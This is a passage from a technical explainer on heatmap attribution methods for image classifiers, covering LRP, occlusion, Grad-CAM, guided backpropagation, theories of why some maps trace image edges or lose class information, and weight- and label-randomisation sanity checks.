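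Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but methods that satisfy it can divide that sum among the inputs differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a black baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole value of 1 to x₁. A method from economics, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and concede that choosing between the two methods is somewhat subjective.

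Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it up one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its share R_j down to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to its weighted sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

For B, h₁ contributes 9 and h₂ contributes −8. The 9 is split in proportion to the terms of the sum 1 + 2, so x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 6. The −8 goes entirely to x₂, so the heatmap is (3, −2). The same steps give (1, 0) for A. Both heatmaps match gradient times input, and Sarpong and Commey report that a standard form of LRP always matches it in ReLU networks without biases.

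LRP has other rules, and users often apply different ones to different layers. One rule amplifies positive contributions. If it doubles them, the maps become (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.6, 0.4) for B. Each map still adds up to 1, but the two classes now look almost alike, and the map for B no longer shows the second pixel's negative effect. Readers therefore need to know which LRP rules produced a map to interpret it.

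### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch p and records how much the score falls:

$$\phi_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

Setting the pixels to 0 in turn gives (1, 0) for A and (3, −2) for B, the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree here because the scores change linearly as the pixels go to 0, which is not always the case. For min(1, 3), covering either input lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the map is (1, 1) and adds up to twice the score. A map can also add up to less than the score when evidence is redundant. If either of two wheels is enough to recognise a bicycle, covering one may change nothing. The map also depends on the colour of the patch. Covering the pixels of the image (1, 2) in turn with grey, at a value of 1, gives (0, 0) for A and (0, −1) for B.

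Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the hidden unit that responded most strongly in the last convolutional layer. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both. In a picture of a car, the unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, the unit responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Although these are only three chosen examples, they show that the map for a class and the map for a strongly active unit can highlight different things.

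Recent occlusion methods search for combinations of regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a photograph into about 64 regions and looks for a small set that gives a high score when the rest is masked. This can find regions that matter only together, which scoring them one at a time can miss, but it takes many runs of the network per image.

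### Grad-CAM and the enlarged activation map

Grad-CAM works with the activation maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of each map Aᵏ to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final step removes negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong to other classes. In VGG-16, the result is a 14 × 14 grid in which each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of the image.

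If h₁ and h₂ are activation maps with only one position each, Grad-CAM gives 3 − 2 = 1 for A and 9 − 8 = 1 for B. Both maps are a uniform 1 over the two pixels, since Grad-CAM assigns a single value to each cell. Averaging the gradients also loses information. If increasing a unit's activation raises the class score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, the unit's weight is 0 and it contributes nothing to the map. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

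The enlarged activation map, which Network Dissection uses, is one hidden unit's activation map stretched to the size of the image. Computing it requires no gradient or class. A bright cell means something in its receptive field excited the unit, but it doesn't show which pixels did. In AlexNet's conv5, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, while each receptive field is 163 pixels wide.

Applying Grad-CAM to a unit in the layer whose maps it combines produces the unit's own activation map. The gradient of the unit's total activity is 1 at every position of that map and 0 at every position of the other units' maps, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum includes only that map.

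### Applying the methods to a hidden unit

To make a heatmap for a hidden unit, the researcher replaces the class score S_c with the unit's activation and ignores the later layers. The table shows the results for h₁ next to those for the two classes. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 1, Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, and occlusion sets pixels to 0.

| Method | Designed for | Class A | Class B | Unit h₁ |
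|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | class scores | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | class scores | (0.98, 0.01) | (2.95, −0.96) | (0.98, 0.98) |
| DeconvNet | hidden units | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | hidden units and outputs | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | outputs | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | outputs | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
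| LRP, basic rule | outputs | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Occlusion | outputs and hidden units | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Grad-CAM | class scores | 1 everywhere | 1 everywhere | 3 everywhere |
| Enlarged activation map | hidden units | – | – | 3 everywhere |

DeconvNet gives (3, 3) for h₁ because it starts from the unit's activation of 3, whereas guided backpropagation here starts from 1.

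A convolutional unit produces a map of activations, so the researcher also has to choose which value to explain, such as the largest activation or the sum over the map. The gradient of the largest activation is nonzero only at pixels in the receptive field of that position, while the gradient of the sum covers the whole image and mixes everything that excited the unit.

A map for h₁ is the same whether the class of interest is A or B, because it shows only where the activation of 3 came from. To measure what the activation does for a class, Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, which applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to a hidden unit h:

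$$\text{Cond}_h = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, h₁ has a conductance of 3 for A and 9 for B, and h₂ has a conductance of −2 for A and −8 for B. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the score. Conductance gives one number for each unit, so it complements the heatmap.

### Turning the numbers into a picture

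The same values can produce quite different heatmaps, depending partly on how negative values are handled. The absolute values of B's gradient map are (3, 1), which no longer show that the second pixel lowers the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign there depends on contrast. A dark ball on a light background gets a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gets a positive one, even if both are equally good evidence of a ball. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is informative.

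Discarding negative values when displaying heatmaps can remove the difference between classes, even when the method distinguishes them. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) and (3, −2), but setting the −2 to zero leaves (1, 0) and (3, 0), which look identical once scaled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative values.

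Scaling each map to its own maximum hides its overall strength, so a unit that barely responds to an image can get a map as bright as that of a unit that responds strongly. Adebayo and colleagues scale their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides the meaningful total that Integrated Gradients values add up to, but argue that readers couldn't see this total in a picture anyway. That is reasonable for judging shapes, but not for comparing how much pixels matter in different maps.

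Smilkov and colleagues compare two classes by scaling their maps to the same range and subtracting one from the other. The guided backpropagation maps for A and B would cancel completely. They found that guided backpropagation seemed to separate the classes worst among the methods they compared on photographs with two kinds of object.

A few extreme pixels can also make the rest of a map look black. If one pixel has a gradient of 100 and all the others are below 1, the others are shown at less than 1% of full brightness. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 × 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then appear equally bright, however much their gradients differ.

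Coarse maps have to be enlarged to match the input image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between two cells with intermediate values. For example, a cell of 0 beside a cell of 4 becomes a smooth slope from 0 to 4. The network did not compute these intermediate values, so the soft edge of a Grad-CAM blob is an effect of the interpolation and does not mark a boundary in the network's output.

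Many papers show the heatmap laid over the photograph. If the colours are transparent, the outlines of the object show through, and a reader may take them for part of the heatmap. Multiplying the map by the image has a stronger effect, because a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the result even if the map has no edge there, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues also propose, multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Its fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, comes from guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM only determines which region stays visible. It is safer to show the heatmap beside the photograph, with positive and negative values distinguished, and to use one colour scale for all the maps being compared.

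### Why one map doesn't carry over to other images

Most of these methods depend on which units are active, and that changes from image to image. For the image (1, 2), the gradient of A is (1, 0). For (1, −0.5), h₂ is inactive and the gradient of A is (1, 1), so the second pixel, which had no effect in the first image, now matters as much as the first pixel. For (−3, 2), h₁ is inactive, so the gradient map for h₁ is blank.

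A heatmap for one image may not show everything a polysemantic unit responds to. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector in the layer below. In a photograph of a cat, the car detector outputs zero and passes no gradient down. The unit's gradient map therefore shows the cat's face, as it would if the unit had no connection to the car detector. Maps from more cat photographs would not reveal that the unit also responds to cars.

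For each unit, Zeiler and Fergus show DeconvNet pictures of the nine images that activate it most strongly. For one unit, the nine images seem to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures all highlight grass in the background. Comparing several images can reveal a shared trigger that would be missed with only one.

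## Why the mathematics of some heatmaps favours edges

Some heatmaps trace the outlines in a photograph even when the network's weights are random. A network with a single filter is enough to show how this can happen.

### One filter and a step in brightness

Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Because the output S is a plain sum, every position sends the same signal, 1, back towards the pixels. The gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is therefore

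$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

a is 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere, and w_km is the weight the filter gives this pixel at an offset of k rows down and m columns across. For a given filter, the result depends only on which of nine neighbouring positions are active, not on the pixel's brightness or the strength of the filter's response.

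In a flat region, the filter computes the same sum everywhere, so the nine positions are either all active or all inactive. The gradient is therefore the same for every pixel inside the region, either the sum of the filter's weights if the positions are active or zero if they are inactive. It can change only where the pattern of active positions changes, which in a clean image is near an edge.

A one-dimensional version is easy to check by hand. Suppose the filter computes −1 times the left neighbour plus 2 times the right neighbour, and the signal is five pixels of brightness 5 followed by five of brightness 1. Pixel j is the right neighbour of position j − 1 and the left neighbour of position j + 1, so its gradient is

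$$2a_{j-1} - a_{j+1}$$

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter's sum at this position | 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Active | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The filter is inactive only at positions 5 and 6, where a bright left neighbour outweighs a dark right one. The gradient is 1 everywhere except at the four pixels around the step, even though one side of the step is five times as bright as the other. The filter is untrained, and the network has no classes.

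The effect depends on the direction of the step. If the signal rises from 1 to 5, the filter's sums are 1, 1, 9, 9, 5 and 5, so the filter is active everywhere. The gradient is 1 at every pixel, and the map shows no edge. The size of the step matters only as a threshold. A drop from 5 to 3 leaves the filter active everywhere, while drops from 5 to 2 and from 5 to 1 produce the same map. One filter therefore picks out some edges and misses others, and a layer with many different filters would miss fewer.

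The example also relies on weights that don't sum to zero. A filter with weights −1 and 1 is closer to the contrast filters that networks learn in their first layer, and it outputs about zero in a flat region. Slight noise then switches it on and off at random, and the gradient jumps between −1, 0 and 1 from pixel to pixel. This may be one reason gradient maps of photographs look speckled instead of showing clean outlines.

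Adebayo and colleagues say only that the result "perhaps" extends to deeper networks. In those networks, the first layer's on-off patterns still shape the gradient, but the signal reaching each position from the layers above is no longer 1 and varies with the position, the trained weights and the chosen class. A gradient map can therefore differ between classes even if edges are visible in it.

The one-layer result also does not explain why guided backpropagation produces much cleaner outlines than the gradient does. The two methods differ only in how they treat negative signals, and every signal in this network is 1, so they give the same map.

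### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the basic rule of LRP can also produce outlines because they multiply by the image. In the one-dimensional example, gradient times input gives 5, 10, 10, −1, −1 and 1 for pixels 3 to 8. For the reversed step, where the gradient was 1 everywhere, it gives 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The jump from 1 to 5 is an edge that was missing from the gradient map, and it comes entirely from the signal. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same values, because dimming the whole signal doesn't change which positions are active.

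Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, S = w · x. Its gradient is w for every image, so with random weights the gradient map is white noise. Integrated Gradients gives x times w, a noisy copy of the image. (They print half this value, which looks like a slip, since the map would then add up to only half the score. Scaling the map hides the difference.)

To isolate the effect, they kept an image fixed and multiplied it by two random vectors in place of gradients. They report that the structure of the image dominates the products, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits. The strength of the effect can be calculated for a simple image of a digit in which a fifth of the pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, with the two random gradients sampled independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The signed products have an expected correlation of zero.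 Their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58 because both maps are black wherever the image is black, so a reader who sees only brightness would notice the same digit in both.

Multiplying each pixel's sensitivity by its value is reasonable, since the product estimates the pixel's contribution to the output. But a recognisable shape in the resulting map is poor evidence that the network has learned anything about that shape, because a network with random weights would produce it too.

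### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image at the end, yet its maps look even more like drawings of the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method partly reconstructs the image from the filters that the image activates.

The analysis starts with a network that has one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer of random weights that produces the class scores. For each image patch, guided backpropagation adds up the weights of the active filters that have a positive connection to the chosen class. A filter is active when its weights have a positive dot product with the patch. If the filters point equally in all directions, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the sum points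 in the same direction as the patch.

Even eight filters give a fair approximation. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (2, 1), and the filters have length 1 and point in eight evenly spaced directions. Four of them are active: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They add up to (2.41, 1), which is close to the patch in direction. For random filters w whose weights are normally distributed with standard deviation c, the average for a patch y is

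$$\mathbb{E}[a\,w] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where a is 1 if the filter is active and ‖y‖ is the patch's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A different class selects a different random subset of the active filters, but with enough filters each subset has nearly the same average. The map therefore hardly depends on the class.

This recovery needs both of guided backpropagation's conditions at the ReLU: the filter must be active and the signal passed back must be positive. The ordinary gradient also uses only active filters, but it adds some and subtracts others, depending on the signs of their connections to the class, so the patch cancels out. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals but also sends them through inactive filters, so the filters point in all directions and cancel out too. Nie and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient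 and DeconvNet both give random noise in this network when it has enough filters.

Max-pooling changes the result for DeconvNet. DeconvNet returns the signal to the position of the maximum in each pooling window. The filter was usually active there, because inactive positions hold zeros, so pooling roughly replaces the missing condition. The replacement is imperfect because a window can contain only zeros, and active positions other than the maximum receive no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's pictures. When they added max-pooling to their random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognisable picture of the cat in the photograph.

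Local connections matter because a small patch is much easier to recover than a whole image. To keep the error below ε, the number of filters N has to grow with the number of weights per filter, p, as

$$N \sim \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes a few thousand filters. A fully connected unit that sees the whole 224 × 224 image has 150,528 weights and would need about 15 million. In the experiments, a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. On a smaller image of 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

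### The error in the proof

Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of their recovery theorem. The current proof assumes that every patch has the same length to get from the average above to the full image. Real photographs don't satisfy this assumption, since a patch of sky is much brighter than a patch of shadow.

Without the assumption, guided backpropagation in a random network recovers the pattern in each patch but not the patch's brightness. Each pixel's value in the map is its brightness times the sum of 1/‖y‖ over the patches that contain it. For the step from 5 to 1, with three-pixel patches, this gives the following values.

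| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the map | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 0.91 | 1.35 | 1.73 |

Dividing each patch by its length makes the bright and dark sides equal in the map, so only the step remains. Reversing the step gives the mirror image of this map, so the edge appears whichever way the step runs, unlike with a single filter. The weaker result is therefore more useful for explaining outlines than the theorem as stated, since a faithful copy of the image would keep the difference between the two sides. The claim that the map barely depends on the class still holds, because the argument for it never used the lengths.

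### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues extend the theorem to deep random networks by treating the signals that reach the first layer as random and independent of its activations. They reason that a unit has so many inputs that no single weight noticeably affects whether it is active. But the recovery theorem works by adding up these small effects over many units. Applied one layer higher, it implies that the signals should resemble the activations they are assumed to be independent of. The experiments still support the conclusion, though not the argument for it. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

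In a trained network the filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges and colour contrasts, so a patch with neither probably activates few of them and barely shows in the map. Later layers remove more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation in a trained VGG-16 with a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The resulting maps looked alike at first glance, but guided backpropagation left out some of the background that the edge detector marked. It behaves like an edge detector followed by a filter that the convolutional layers have learned.

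That learned filter seems to depend little on the class. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes and found it much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

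Their mathematical reason for this is less convincing. They show that histograms of the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer look alike, and infer that backpropagating from any unit in the layer produces almost the same image. But two units can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on different inputs.

### How the choice of class gets lost

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, give a different reason why the class can disappear from a heatmap. It applies to methods that pass back only positive contributions, including a popular version of LRP. These methods multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries.

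Multiplying by a matrix like this mixes the entries of the signal without ever subtracting one from another, so different signals grow more alike. Suppose every layer uses the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the starting signals for two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
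| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |

The gap between the classes shrinks to 30% of its previous size at each layer, and after ten layers it is about 0.000006. Both signals approach (0.429, 0.571).

Sixt and colleagues prove that the same happens when the matrices differ. Their theorem covers an endless sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit, provided that no column of the limit is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Applied to any starting signal v, it gives

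$$c\,\gamma^{T} v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c$$

The class signal affects only the number γ · v, which multiplies the whole map. Scaling the map to a standard brightness keeps only the sign of that number.

This happens because the columns of a product of non-negative matrices all lie in the same quadrant. Each further multiplication replaces them with positive mixtures of the previous columns, so the cone that contains them narrows to a single line.

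A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the speed of this narrowing matters more than its limit. In a simulation with matrices of VGG-16's sizes, Sixt and colleagues found that the product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. This happens more slowly in convolutional layers, because positions far apart share no inputs and their columns are at right angles. The signal can lose its detail at each position while keeping some information about which positions matter. In ResNet-50, whose last convolutional maps are only 7 × 7, a few 3 × 3 filters connect most positions.

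To test trained networks, they sent 1,000 pairs of random signals back from the last layer, across 200 images, and measured the angle between the signals in each pair as they moved towards the input. All the modified methods they tested, except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, brought the signals to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. One LRP setting with large negative weights aligned them less in VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. The table shows which methods lose information about the class and why.

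| Methods | Loses the class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | yes | product of non-negative matrices |
| LRP with positive contributions doubled | yes, in tests | positive entries dominate |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | yes, in tests | patterns estimated from the data point largely in one direction |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | yes, in tests | a ReLU on the backward signal |
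| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, basic LRP | no | they use the true gradient |
| DeepLIFT | no | positive and negative contributions affect each other |
| Grad-CAM, occlusion | no | neither passes a modified signal back to the pixels |

RectGrad is a stricter form of guided backpropagation that also drops weak positive signals, and DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference image instead of derivatives. The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation and its relatives because their matrices can have negative entries. Sixt and colleagues treat the failure of those methods separately and cite Nie and colleagues' explanation. For PatternAttribution, they have measurements and a plausible mechanism but no proof.

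The best evidence that negative values make the difference comes from a modified version of DeepLIFT. Sixt and colleagues stopped positive and negative contributions from mixing, which turns the method into two separate chains of same-signed matrices. The modified method converged, as the theory predicts.

Common repairs act only near the output. One variant of LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and positive contributions in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the upper layers affected how bright each area of its maps was, but not the detail within an area. Another repair subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. If the two maps are almost identical, this scales a tiny difference up to full brightness.

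The theorem shows that the map ends up as c whichever class the user picks. c depends on the image and, among the network's layers, mostly on those nearest the pixels. The outlines, which are not part of the theorem, come from what those early layers respond to and, in methods that also multiply by the image, from the image itself.

### The alignment account

A more recent theory tries to cover both families. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) observe that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with positive contributions and deep Taylor decomposition all delete negative terms during the backward pass. They call this a negative filtering rule and argue that it makes the backward signal resemble the layer's activations and, at the input, the image. They measure this resemblance, or alignment, by cosine similarity.

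A line of algebra shows why deleting negative terms helps. Suppose active unit i has weights wᵢ, so that its activation is Aᵢ = wᵢ · x, and receives the signal rᵢ from above. The signal passed down is the sum of rᵢwᵢ, and its product with the input is

$$x \cdot \sum_i r_i w_i = \sum_i r_i A_i$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so removing the terms with negative rᵢ can only increase this sum. A larger sum doesn't guarantee a higher cosine similarity, though, because the signal's length also changes. The theory therefore requires two theorems to link the larger sum to a higher cosine similarity.

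One of them repeats the recovery result for a single hidden layer under a milder assumption. Nie and colleagues assumed normally distributed weights, while Zheng and colleagues assume only that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. Normally distributed weights satisfy this, as do others, such as weights drawn from a ring.

LRP heatmaps seem to resemble the image largely because the method multiplies by the image. If the method keeps only positive weights and the filters are random, the average signal at pixel i is roughly proportional to 1 + xᵢ, for a patch x scaled to length 1. In a patch of 27 values, a typical xᵢ is about 0.2, so most of the signal is a uniform background with a faint copy of the image added. The final multiplication by x then produces something close to the image.

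The other theorem deals with deep networks, where Zheng and colleagues recognise that the backward signals and the activations are no longer independent. They compare a signal that exactly matches a layer's activations with a random one, and prove that the matching signal gives better alignment one layer down. For example, if two active units have activations 3 and 1 and perpendicular weights of length 1, weighting them by their activations gives an alignment of 3.16/‖x‖, while weighting them equally gives 2.83/‖x‖. Better alignment at one layer should therefore improve alignment at the layer below.

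The two theorems suit different layers. The recovery theorem needs many more filters than each filter has weights, while the depth theorem needs all the filters to be perpendicular to each other, which is impossible if there are more filters than weights per filter. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so at most 27 of them can be perpendicular. Its last layers have 512 filters with 4,608 weights each, which can be nearly perpendicular but are far too few for good recovery in one step. Measurements are better evidence here than the proofs. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient with a filtering rule layer by layer from the top, the map's alignment with the image rose steadily in both random and trained networks, and was higher in the random ones.

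They also offer an explanation for why trained networks keep edges and lose the rest. They replaced the signal arriving from the layers above with a middle layer's activations, so anything missing from the map must have been lost between that layer and the pixels. In one picture of a bird, the branches around it reappeared but the colours did not. By this reasoning, the lower layers discard colour and the upper layers discard the background. Only the bird's outline and texture remain in an ordinary guided backpropagation map.

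### How the three accounts compare

| Account | Methods covered | Main assumption | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | guided backpropagation; DeconvNet with max-pooling | many random filters with normal weights, on small patches | the map resembles the image for any class |
| Sixt and colleagues | mainly methods that pass back positive contributions | enough layers of non-negative matrices | the choice of class disappears |
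| Zheng and colleagues | guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with positive contributions, deep Taylor decomposition | filters that point in all directions equally | the map resembles the image, across methods |

Zheng and colleagues overstate how decisively their experiments favour their account over the other two. To test it against Nie and colleagues' account, they compared normally distributed weights, ring-shaped weights and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The ring-shaped weights did as well as the normally distributed ones, which supports the milder assumption. This doesn't contradict the older theorem, which gives a sufficient condition and doesn't cover other weights.

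The uniform weights did much worse, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the weights' uneven directions. This explanation seems doubtful given the size of the patches, because a sum of 27 independent uniform weights is already close to normally distributed, so the active filters should still average to nearly the right direction. Adebayo and colleagues also report identical results with normal and uniform weights in their own randomisation tests. Something else about the setup may have caused the difference.

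To challenge Sixt and colleagues' rank-one theory, other researchers deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that the theory predicts no change. But the theorem excludes matrices with all-zero or perpendicular columns, which heavy deletion tends to create, and Sixt and colleagues accept that the upper layers can influence which positions are bright. The experiment does show that some changes to the upper layers affect the maps.

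The accounts are largely compatible, since each traces the problem to the loss of negative values. They differ most in what a reader may conclude from a map. Nie and colleagues regard guided backpropagation as in principle unrelated to the network's decision, while Zheng and colleagues regard its maps as showing the information the network used. The tests with trained layers support a view between these two. Nie and colleagues found that a VGG-16 with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected ones gave almost the same guided backpropagation map as the fully trained network. The map therefore reflects what the convolutional layers have learned to let through, such as the bird and not the branches, but not how the last layers use it to choose between classes.

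## Tests that randomise the network or its labels

Most of the proofs about heatmaps concern random or simplified networks. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two more direct tests, which compare a trained network's heatmap with one from an altered network. One test randomises the trained network's weights, and the other trains a network on randomised labels. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing something that only the original network had learned.

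### Scrambling weights from the top layer down

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step, the researchers recompute the heatmap for the same image and compare it with the original. Their main example was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomised it one block at a time, including the biases and batch-normalisation values, and after 17 stages none of its learned values remained.

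The early stages randomise the layers that turn features into class scores but leave the layers that detect edges, textures and parts. A map that changes only in later stages depends on the features the network detects, but hardly on how those features determine the class scores. In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a single layer and left the others trained.

### Retraining on permuted labels

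For the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network of the same design until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared this network's heatmaps for new images with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran the test on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but not on ImageNet.

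The memorising network has trained weights, unlike a scrambled one, so this test specifically checks whether a map depends on the relation between images and their true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a CT scan: if the map looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it did not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

### Measuring how similar two maps are

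Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. One version uses the signed scores and the other their absolute values, and this choice can reverse the result. If three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 in one map and −3, 2 and 1 in the other, the rank correlation is −1 for the signed scores and 1 for the absolute values.

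The third measure divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, counts the directions of the edges in each cell, and correlates the counts. The fourth, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows A and B at the same place in the two maps:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_A m_B + C_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + C_2}{v_A + v_B + C_2}$$

Here m is a window's mean, v is its variance, cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. If the windows have equal means and variances and the constants are negligible, SSIM equals their correlation.

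Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to find out what score indicates no similarity. All four similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This sets a baseline for noisy maps, but two smooth maps can resemble each other by chance. For instance, if both are brightest in the middle, they will correlate regardless of what the networks learned.

### Results by method

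| Method | Weights scrambled | Labels permuted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially | passes |
| SmoothGrad | changes | changes substantially | passes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | breaks into separate patches | passes |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change | depends on the measure |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still covers most of the digit | fails |
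| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changes | – | fails |

Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on every network and data set, and its maps barely changed whichever single layer the researchers scrambled. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton, the maps from the trained and fully random versions were practically indistinguishable. This is what we would expect from the analyses of guided backpropagation as image recovery.

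In Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a bird, its shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had random weights. The maps also still resembled the originals by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and edge directions, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the image. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reanalysis in which Integrated Gradients passes the weight test once the maps keep their signs, so the result depends on how people display the maps.

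The passes need qualifying too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that as the weights become random, SmoothGrad's map of the bird comes to resemble a noisy edge detector's output rather than pure noise. Grad-CAM passes because its maps visibly change, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were as high as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM enlarges an 8 × 8 grid to 299 × 299 pixels, while the SSIM windows were only 5 pixels wide. The map is almost flat within a window that small, so its variance there is close to zero and C₂ keeps the second factor of the formula near 1, even if the bright region has moved.

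### The comparison with an edge detector

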